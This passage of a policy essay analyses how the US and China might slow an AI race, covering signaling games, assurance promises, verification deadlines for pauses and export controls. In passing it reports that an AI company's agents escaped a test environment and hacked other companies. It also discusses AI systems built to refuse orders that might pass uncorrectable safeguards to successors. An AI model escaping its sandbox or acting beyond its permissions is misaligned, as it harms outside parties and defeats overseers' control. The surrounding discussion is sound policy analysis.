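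In the assurance game described earlier, a peaceful state holds back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Suppose it expects peaceful rivals to hold back and aggressive ones to race, and thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is peaceful. It will race. Now suppose the rival sends a signal that every peaceful state would send, but that only a quarter of aggressive states would be willing to fake. Out of 100 possible rivals, all 40 peaceful ones and 15 of the 60 aggressive ones would send it. Since 40 of those 55 are peaceful, the chance that this rival is peaceful rises to about 73%, which is above two-thirds, so the state now holds back.

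If 20 of the 60 aggressive rivals faked the signal, the chance would be exactly two-thirds. If more than a third of them faked it, the signal would fail.

Reassurance is harder when trust is lower. If the state's trust had started at 0.2, the signal would work only if at most one in eight aggressive rivals faked it. The signal is also weaker when fewer peaceful rivals are willing to send it. If trust starts at 0.4 but only half of peaceful rivals dare to send the signal, it works only if at most one in six aggressive rivals fakes it.

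A useful signal therefore has to be a step that most peaceful states would be willing to take but most aggressive states would not. Offensive realists doubt that such signals exist. They believe states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions and have to assume the worst. In their view, if a step is safe enough for a frightened state to take, an aggressive state can easily take it too in order to appear peaceful.

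Kydd answered them with a model in which two states interact twice. In the first round, each can show its intentions by cooperating when less is at stake. In the second, each decides whether to trust the other with the main prize. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model in a laboratory with these second-round payments:

| Outcome for the player | Peaceful player | Aggressive player |
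|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Exploits the other's cooperation | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | $0 | $0 |

The first-round payments were the same amounts multiplied by α, which varied from 0.2 to 2. Let *t* be the chance that the other player is peaceful, and suppose players trust anyone who cooperated in the first round.

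An aggressive player who cooperates in the first round gives up a third of α dollars, whatever the other player does. If the other player is peaceful, the aggressive player can exploit them in the second round and get $1 instead of $0.33. So an aggressive player will fake cooperation if α is less than 2*t*.

A peaceful player gains from cooperating in the first round if the other player is peaceful too, and loses if the other is aggressive. It can also gain in the second round, when two peaceful players can trust each other. When *t* is below one-half, it will cooperate as long as α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). This limit is always higher than 2*t*, so there is a range of α in which peaceful players cooperate and aggressive ones don't.

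| Chance that the other player is peaceful | Aggressive players stop faking when α is above | Peaceful players still cooperate when α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Kydd concluded that peaceful states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. They have to start with a smaller step when trust is low, which supports Osgood's advice. But the table also shows that the first step can be too small, because an aggressive state loses little by copying a trivial gesture. And when trust is very low, the range of first steps that work is so narrow that a government could easily miss it.

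### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game repeatedly in random pairs. Each player knew whether they were peaceful or aggressive, but knew only that the other player had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being peaceful. After the first round, they guessed the other player's type and said how sure they were.

The signal worked roughly as Kydd expected. When the first-round stakes (α) were 0.2, peaceful players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was peaceful. When α was 2, they sent nearly 85 percent, but many peaceful players would not risk cooperating. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when α was between these values.

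Players still cooperated much less than the model predicted. With all levels of initial trust combined, the highest rate of second-round cooperation between two peaceful players was just over 40 percent. With high initial trust, it reached 54 percent. With low trust, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Peaceful players were often needlessly pessimistic, refusing to cooperate 43 percent of the time in situations where cooperation was the better choice. With high trust and α at 0.6, for example, they could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and only $0.65 by refusing. After seeing others cooperate, those who refused judged them correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes suggest that assuming the worst is a habit of some people rather than a rational response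 to uncertainty. Officials may be better at this than students, but a government cannot count on its rival's officials being trusting.

Kydd's result also depends on the size of the final prize. Suppose *t* is one-third and everything else stays the same, except that an aggressive player could get more than $2.33, instead of $1, by exploiting a trusting opponent in the second round. That player would then fake cooperation at any first-round stakes a peaceful player would accept, so the range in the table would disappear. Superintelligence might be a prize of this kind if it gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

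### Promises about overwhelming power

Patell and Guest address this hard case by asking how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. The restraint they discuss applies to how a country uses powerful AI and does not require it to build AI more slowly.

They start from four kinds of costly signal that the political scientists James Fearon and Kai Quek identified:

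| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it money or trouble? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost | Assets left with a third party |

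Fearon and Quek mostly studied how states show that they are willing to fight. Patell and Guest use a simple game to study the opposite problem of how a state shows that it is restrained. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war to stop A while it still can. If B doesn't attack, A gets a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Using it is worth a great deal to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

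Sunk costs cannot reassure B in this game. Suppose A would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive A would gain 100 from using its advantage. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 10 to send a signal that prevented war. An aggressive A would accept a loss of up to 110, because preventing war would save it 10 and let it gain the 100 later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one, so B learns nothing from seeing A bear it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them however it uses its power.

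Tying hands can work because A's loss depends on what it does later. If A would lose at least 100 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive A would keep it, so B would not need to know what kind of state A was.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country benefited. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country that dominated them all might not care. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by becoming a tyrant instead of an admired leader, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

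With a reducible cost, the United States would hand over something valuable in advance and get it back, or go on using it, only if it kept its word. This would not rely on anyone's anger at a broken promise. Here too, what the United States stood to lose would have to be worth more than what it could gain by breaking the promise.

### When power and intentions change

One difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that seems enormous today might seem trivial to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. If AI made the American economy many times larger, for example, the United States could easily afford to forfeit a sum that would hurt it now. Its present behavior is also weak evidence of what it would do once other countries could no longer resist it.

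Another difficulty, which they call the type shift problem, is that a restrained state may become aggressive. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders who stay may want more as they gain power. In the model, B will tolerate some risk of this, but only up to the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a war, B will attack when it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive. A sincere promise from one president may not bring the risk that low.

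That calculation assumes B is certain that A will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If B thought there was only a one-in-four chance of this, it would tolerate a 40 percent chance of A turning aggressive. Patell and Guest think real adversaries would have such doubts. Adversaries might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then. Partial reassurance is therefore much more useful with a rival that worries America might gain a decisive advantage than with one that is convinced it soon will.

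Another approach is to make it impossible for the United States to trample its rivals, instead of only discouraging it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities trampling would require, such as designing new superweapons, or that would refuse to use them even when ordered to. If the guarantee held, it would protect rivals no matter how much the United States stood to gain or who was president.

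Nobody knows how to make such a guarantee. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would also need to know that the systems it could inspect were safe and that there were no secret ones. AI that only did ordinary scientific research could still produce discoveries useful for conquest. A system that kept the guarantee might also help build a successor that did not. Developers could try to make each system pass the guarantee on to the next, but they might then be unable to correct any mistake they had built in. The better the guarantee worked against a future president, the greater this danger would be.

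### What a government could do

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, beginning with diplomacy. Private assurances prove little because they are easy to give, but regular talks can give a rival some evidence of what American officials want, and repeated assurances give it a way to notice if their aims change. American officials can also learn from talks whether earlier promises have reassured the rival, which they may otherwise discover too late.

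The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI systems to behave. It already promised this respect when it signed the UN Charter. Even a specification that was easy to change would be some evidence of American intentions. Public rules for changing the specification, limits on who can use versions without the safeguard, and audits whenever someone removed the safeguard would make a quiet reversal harder.

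Special hardware might one day stop AI systems from acquiring certain dangerous abilities, but it could take several years to develop.

Other proposals concern who controls American power. A president could appoint officials with a record of measured views on the use of force. The Pentagon could stop withholding details about AI-derived weapons from its reports to Congress on its most secret programs. Congress could insist that presidents consult it before attacking a foreign state, and could tighten the exceptions that let them delay telling it about covert action. The wording of a consultation requirement would matter, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and be over in an hour. A bill introduced in 2014 dealt only with combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week.

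Some of these measures could make a race worse. If the Pentagon rewrote its rules on autonomous weapons to reassure China, Chinese officials might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have much better weapons. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk, which is more serious for someone who wants to slow a race than for someone who only wants to avoid a war.

Their more speculative proposals include escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until a state has kept its promise. The United States might wait to get its property back and attack afterwards, so Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which could stay in escrow indefinitely. The United States would put a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

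It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. An aggressive United States might also try to take them back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would automatically disable American data centers or weapons if the United States struck first. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

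### From preventing a war to slowing a race

Patell and Guest mainly want to prevent a war. They mention in passing that the same fears might push other countries into reckless AI development, but they do not work out how to stop that. Using their ideas to slow a race goes beyond what they argue, and slowing a race is in some ways harder than preventing a war.

A state that fears its rival usually loses less by racing than by going to war. Suppose, as before, that B would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being trampled. Suppose racing would lose it 2 and halve its chance of being trampled. B would race whenever it thought that chance was above 4 percent, but it would go to war only if it thought the chance was above 10 percent. Assurances strong enough to prevent a war might therefore fail to stop the race.

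A promise not to trample the loser also addresses only the fear of losing. Suppose that in the earlier assurance game, the promise raises the value of holding back against a racing rival from 0 to 1. A state would then need to be only 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 67 percent, to hold back itself. The same change would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing would still give a higher payoff against a rival that held back and no lower a payoff against one that raced. A state that wants to win, and not just to avoid losing, will keep racing even if it believes the promise.

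Promising not to misuse a lead is also in tension with hurrying to get one, and a rival may regard the hurry as better evidence of American intentions than the promise. Under Osgood's method, the United States would also take a visible step to slow down. Because this would give up part of the lead, it would be a stronger signal, but also more dangerous if the rival turned out to be aggressive.

### Whether rivals believe assurances

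In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro provide some evidence against critics' frequent claim that a rival will interpret restraint as weakness. They asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the government during a crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. They varied whether China was militarily stronger than the United States in the region, and whether it had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or pressed for more concessions.

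When China had kept its agreement, respondents rated its assurances about a third of a point more believable on a five-point scale. They were also about 13 percent less willing to resist its demand. But they were just as likely to believe its threats, so China's reputation for restraint did not make it look weak. This only partly answers the critics, because China had shown restraint by keeping an agreement. A state that slows its AI development on its own gives something up without getting anything in return, and a rival might judge that differently.

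The same experiment bears on the worry that strong states will break their promises. Respondents rated China's assurances about a fifth of a point less believable when it had military superiority. A record of restraint more than made up for this, but it might not do so for a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which is far greater than superiority in one region. Cebul and colleagues also mention the Libyan leader Muammar al-Gadhafi, who gave up his nuclear program after the United States assured him that it would not press for regime change. The United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011, which may give other governments reason to doubt American promises about AI.

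Breaking a promise damages a country's reputation. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 Americans about a massive future military buildup by either China, a US rival, or Japan, a US ally. Some also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This lowered their belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but in Japan's by only 0.16 for much the same behavior.

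This supports the idea that public promises constrain a state, at least while it still needs other countries to believe it. The evidence that voters at home punish broken promises of peace is weaker. Takei notes that two earlier experiments found such an effect, but an attempt to repeat one of them did not. Laws and institutions would be harder for a new president to abandon than a speech, though Congress can also change its mind. Osgood's method suggests a more modest way to deal with changes of leader. If a state regularly takes small steps, its rival can see whether each new government continues them and need not risk much on any one leader's word.

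Whether a signal works also depends on what the rival already believes. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) found that people tend to accept signals that fit their existing beliefs and dismiss those that don't. This is a serious problem for Kydd's theory, in which everyone agrees on what a signal costs and reveals. A Chinese official who is convinced that the United States wants to hold China down could dismiss an American pause as a trick or a sign of technical trouble.

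The sender's reputation also matters. In two survey experiments in 2021, more than 4,500 Americans read about a future Russian president who closed some of his country's military bases in the Arctic. They generally thought he was less sincere if he had a reputation for preferring force to diplomacy, and closing more bases did not narrow the gap. But voters at home tend to be more comfortable when a hawkish leader makes peace, so the leaders who can most easily offer restraint may be the hardest for rivals to believe.

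The Arctic experiments also suggest that the balance of power affects how people respond. When Russia remained the stronger side in the region even after closing bases, Americans strongly opposed closing any of their own, whatever the Russian president's reputation. If Chinese leaders think the same way, a small American concession will do little to slow them while they believe they are behind. A larger concession might slow them, but the United States would have to give up much of its lead before it knew whether China would respond.

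## The view that verified agreements and shared safety standards can

A conditional agreement avoids the risk of moving first. Each side holds back only while the other does, and starts racing again if it catches the other cheating. Neither has to trust the other's intentions, because each relies on its rival's interest in keeping the deal. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in September 2026 dismissed an AI pause by saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". His objection is much weaker against a deal under which American restraint would end as soon as Chinese restraint did, provided that Washington found out in time.

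### How soon a state has to catch cheating

Suppose two states repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Under their agreement, both hold back and each gets 3 per period. If one state cheats, it gets 5 per period until the other notices. After that, both race permanently and each gets 1 per period.

Let *n* now be the number of periods the cheating stays hidden. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value of a point next period relative to a point now. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and because there may be no next period if somebody wins first.

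Averaged over time with these weights, cheating earns 5 − 4*d*^*n* per period, while keeping the agreement earns 3. Keeping it therefore pays if

*d*^*n* ≥ 1/2.

If *d* is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as cheating is detected within six periods. If *d* is 0.7, cheating must be detected within one period. If *d* is below 0.5, a state would cheat even if its rival detected it after one period.

Agreements are also harder to sustain when cheating brings a larger gain. If racing unnoticed were worth 21 per period instead of 5, *d*^*n* would have to be at least 0.9, so a state with a *d* of 0.9 would cheat unless its rival could catch it after one period. This illustrates Aschenbrenner's worry about secret crash programmes. The calculation also depends on an honest state being able to race on roughly equal terms once it discovers the cheating. The prospect of discovery would not deter a state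 that expected to win before it was caught.

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work with far from perfect inspection, because they treat the race as an assurance game. In their account, inspection mainly has to create some initial confidence, which then grows as each state sees the other comply. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, though, the deadline applies in full.

A period in this calculation is the time a cheat needs to gain a meaningful advantage, so its length can vary. Yearly inspections might be enough when AI improves slowly. But if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up, a year could cover several periods, and *d* would fall as well.

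### Why time runs short during a pause

Even a pause that both sides obey can become harder to police. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan examined how long such a deal could last.

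In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore runs faster.

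Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for racing while the other waits, 1 for a mutual race and 0.6 for waiting while the other races. With those payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheating country before it draws level is enough to deter cheating. But when there is less time to catch it, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance at 32 percent, and both countries pay for the inspections.

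| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to draw level | Value of the agreement after inspection costs (a mutual race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the countries would rather race than pay for inspections. Halving their cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

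Gan chose the inspection costs and national payoffs for illustration, so these are not forecasts. The more robust general result is that as long as chips accumulate during a pause, the same gap in ability gives less and less warning. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow this decline, but both countries would have to give up much more.

### What a shared safety standard changes

If thorough testing delays each new AI system by three months, a state that tests while its rival doesn't will fall three months behind. If both have to run the same tests, both are delayed equally, so a government that already wanted to be careful can test thoroughly without falling behind.

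A rule that binds only one side can make a catastrophe more likely. Gan tested a limit on monthly risk that slows the leader's development whenever the risk exceeds it. If the follower is ignored, the limit lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower is racing, the limit raises the chance that either side causes a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets a less careful rival catch up. These percentages also depend on assumed inputs, including the 75 percent, which Gan took from an AI Futures Project scenario.

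A shared standard still leaves each state wanting to do only the minimum. Suppose a standard raised a racing state's safety level in Roussel and colleagues' model from 85 to 95 percent, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2. By their formulas, a state that did only the minimum would have a 56 percent chance of beating an equally matched but careful rival, down from 68 percent. If both did the minimum, the chance of catastrophe would be 5 percent instead of 15 percent. But because doing the minimum would be less dangerous, the harm from losing control, *C*, would have to exceed 1.21, up from 0.76, for a state to take more care than the standard required.

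Safety work can also help sustain a broader agreement. In Gan's main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits both countries to the same safety research, staying in becomes less dangerous while leaving remains as dangerous, so each has more to lose by cheating. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, provided that checking the extra research doesn't cost too much.

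A state can share some safety research without any agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. America was safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control.

### What each agreement asks a rival to give up

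Proposals for agreements differ enormously in what they demand.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What it could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-notification channel | Secrecy about some accidents | Less embarrassment |
| Shared safety standard | Time saved by skipping tests | A few months on each new system |
| Cap on the pace of development | Some progress that it could safely or unsafely have made | A lead that grows until somebody notices |
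| Moratorium | All progress past an agreed line | Possibly the whole prize |

The Center for American Progress suggests starting with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings, and the two governments took up the idea of an incident channel in September 2026. Such a channel might affect the race, though only indirectly, because news of a serious accident could persuade a rival that the technology is more dangerous than it had thought.

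American and Chinese companies both signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which sets a modest precedent for shared standards. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter approach that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

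Judging by Gan's figures, a mutual moratorium seems better than a unilateral one mainly because it can last longer. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both cuts it to 27 percent. But the leader can't pause alone for more than a year without being overtaken, while a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the chance to 7 percent.

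### The staff letter and the think-tank plan

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They warned that AI systems that can do AI research could improve faster than people could understand or control them. They also acknowledged that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

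The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, complained that the wording played down the danger of extinction. The blogger thezvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the vagueness was deliberate and had let more people sign.

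The letter is useful evidence that people inside the race see their own speed as partly a response to competitors. The companies' endorsements are weaker evidence of what they would do, because supporting a future option requires very little of them today. In September, legislators sought more than endorsements in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

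The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a way to put "pacing" into practice. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers into safety work or serving customers. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate could accept this, since they expect nobody to reach the thresholds. AI might still improve much faster under such a system than it does today.

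Two of IFP's 23 recommendations concern diplomacy. One is that the United States and China write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and start discussing how to check compliance, including whether to inspect each other or use a third party. The other is that countries with national AI institutes develop common guidelines and ways to check compliance. Neither would limit anything yet, but they would shorten the delay between a decision to hold back and an agreement that both sides could check, which matters if the warning time is only months.

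### A cartel of states and firms

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think limits on AI itself will fail. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, and both are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would also learn military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general, but they think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to single out because it would need the largest data centers.

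Vaynman and Volpe propose instead to keep military AI recognizable. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive hardware or make decisions in ways that people can follow. Members would audit each other and supply advanced military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules. Rivals could then see more of what they were competing against and later negotiate limits on particular weapons.

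Companies might join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified wood, for example. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments, which buy a great deal of AI, could put similar pressure on AI companies.

The cartel would do little to slow a race to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe say it can work only if secret advantages are small and short-lived, and if the first state to build AGI can't use it to eliminate its adversaries. Advocates of racing fear a situation in which these conditions fail. If the conditions hold, the winner's advantage is modest and states have less reason to race.

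### Enforcement and countries left outside

No higher authority can punish the United States or China for violating an agreement. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that states must be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Katzke and Futerman reply that the fear of such a conflict may be enough, but this again assumes that governments see the race as an assurance game.

The usual punishment for cheating on a pause is to start racing again, but a state may be too afraid of a race to do it. With Gan's original payoffs, the leader prefers a mutual race to waiting while the follower cheats. But if a mutual race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait, so the follower can cheat without expecting to be punished. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable again. Cooperation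 is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Another approach is to build the rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much a state could improve its chance of winning by suddenly abandoning it. An agreement that relies only on verification may do badly on this test, because inspectors can report a breakout but can't stop it.

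Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Vaynman and Volpe disagree, because Europe and private companies also have significant AI capabilities. American and Chinese developers already use large numbers of chips in other countries, so even a two-party agreement would need those countries' help.

Ball's answer is reasonable for the first few years, since nobody else is close to the leaders, but it becomes less so over time. IFP cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years, which many more countries and companies could afford. Two leading powers can use an agreement to gain time for safety research, but they can't expect it to keep superintelligence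 out of everyone else's reach indefinitely.

### When the agreement ends

In Gan's model, a secret programme launched in about the last four months of a 36-month pause would not catch up before the pause ended, because cheating takes time to bring a benefit. This suggests that it is partly mistaken to worry that a fixed end date invites cheating because neither side can punish the other after the last day.

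The restart is more troubling, because if both countries keep adding chips during a 36-month pause, the leader can then make in about 3.6 months the progress that would have taken 18 months without a pause. Safety researchers would have had three extra years to prepare, but after the restart they would have much less time to correct a mistake.

Gan's low estimates of danger also assume that the first country to finish ends the threat from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. After a 24-month pause, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 7 percent under that assumption and 79 percent if the second country completes its own, less careful programme. A pause that doesn't lead to shared safety methods may therefore only postpone most of the danger.

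### Whether the rules would freeze the leader's lead

A country that is behind has an obvious reason to suspect a proposal that every country stop where it is. In September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded in a post that Washington distinguish security threats from technological competition and prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies". The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already delayed some American models while leaving Chinese ones alone. But the US government has kept its rules for these delays secret, so they are poor evidence to a suspicious foreign official.

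IFP's plan gives such an official more to worry about. Alongside talks with China, IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It thinks these steps could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, which would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

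In Gan's model, a longer lead has two opposing effects on an agreement. It gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, which makes the agreement easier to police. But it may also convince the follower that it would do badly in an open race and has little to gain from an agreement that preserves its weak position. In Gan's main example, each country would get half of the control over the world that a contested race would bring, and the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If the leader would get 55 percent instead, the agreement lasts 10.8 months, and at 60 percent it lasts only 2.9.

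A limit can stop each country where it is, which preserves the gap, or stop them all at the same level of ability, which lets the follower catch up while the leader waits. China would have more reason to accept the second kind, but it would be harder to police, because once the two countries were level, a secret programme would immediately put the cheat ahead. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can work only if a small lead is not decisive. With the same costs as before, this means a cheat must need at least seven months of secret progress to gain a decisive advantage.

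## The view that pressure and inducements can

A state that cannot get its rival's agreement may still be able to make racing less attractive to the rival. It can withhold technology the rival needs to race, threaten to stop the rival's project if it gets too far, or offer something better than a race. Withholding technology does not require the rival's trust, but threats and offers work only if the rival believes them.

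### Withholding the means to race

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic, argues that tighter export controls could help the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It puts the present lead at several months or more. Anthropic argues that when two countries are close, companies feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In its view, a longer lead would relieve that pressure and give the United States more leverage over China on AI governance and trade. Anthropic therefore expects China to be more willing to cooperate if it has fallen behind.

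In Abraham and colleagues' model, a rival with little hope of winning might also hurry less, because haste gains it less. In the earlier example, haste raised a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, an expected gain of 2. If a shortage of chips means that haste raises the chance only from 5 to 10 percent, the expected gain is 0.4, and a modest risk of disaster would outweigh it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the trailing state often races anyway, because cutting corners still improves its chances a good deal. Whether a chip shortage slows a rival therefore depends on how much the rival can still gain by being careless.

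Export controls can work only if China cannot easily replace American chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, called computing power China's "principal chokepoint" in his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*. He also cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, so smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale.

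A lead gives a country room to be careful but doesn't ensure that it will be. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, which would be surprising if American companies were using much of it for extra safety work. The "breathing room" in that scenario is used to set rules and norms for AI. Feith argued for controls mainly on grounds of military strength, economic advantage and political freedom. A government could accept those reasons, keep the controls and still develop AI as fast as possible. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

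### What dearer computing does to safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers who buy computing power and divide it between making their systems more capable and making them safer. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' combined capability. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster that harms them all.

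Let *s* be the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so that *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. Spending on safety raises *s*, but greater capability lowers it. Three numbers govern the result: α is how strongly safety responds to computing power, β is how strongly capability responds to it, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as capability grows. If a developer buys *k* times as much computing power and divides it as before, its odds change by a factor of

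*k*^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with *s* = 9 doubles its computing power. Its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90 to about 86 percent if θ is 2, but rises to about 91 percent if θ is 0.5. For identical developers who all pay the same price, Jensen and colleagues found that raising the price of computing makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. They think it more likely that safety and capability conflict substantially, which favors higher prices.

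Export controls raise the price of computing for only one side. The closest equivalent in the model is a subsidy that makes computing cheaper for one developer than for its competitor. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the competitor can hardly compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A small one can make a disaster more likely, because the favored developer uses its cheaper computing to build more capable systems while the race is still close. This supports Anthropic's preference for a commanding lead over a narrow one, but it also suggests that half-enforced controls could be worse than none.

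The result for large subsidies assumes that developers value capability only because it helps them win. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not strictly hold if developers also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Real developers do want this. Anthropic, for example, expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs and economic growth, so a leader with no serious competitor would still have reasons to hurry.

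In the model, helping the more careful developer is not always the safer choice. If one developer is only somewhat more worried than its competitor about how hard safety is to achieve, subsidizing it often makes a disaster more likely. If the two differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often safer to subsidize the one with less to lose. That developer is more tempted to cut corners under competitive pressure, and the advantage from a subsidy reduces that pressure. Its more cautious competitor won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

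This complicates the argument that the United States should lead because its companies are more careful. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. If Chinese labs are less careful because they are behind, putting them further behind may not improve their habits. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at selected values but did not prove them, so the results show what could happen rather than what usually will.

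### Containment and self-reliance

The main objection to export controls is that China's leaders see them as a sign that the United States wants to contain their country, and so have a stronger reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Controls might then slow China for a few years but leave it more determined to race and harder to influence.

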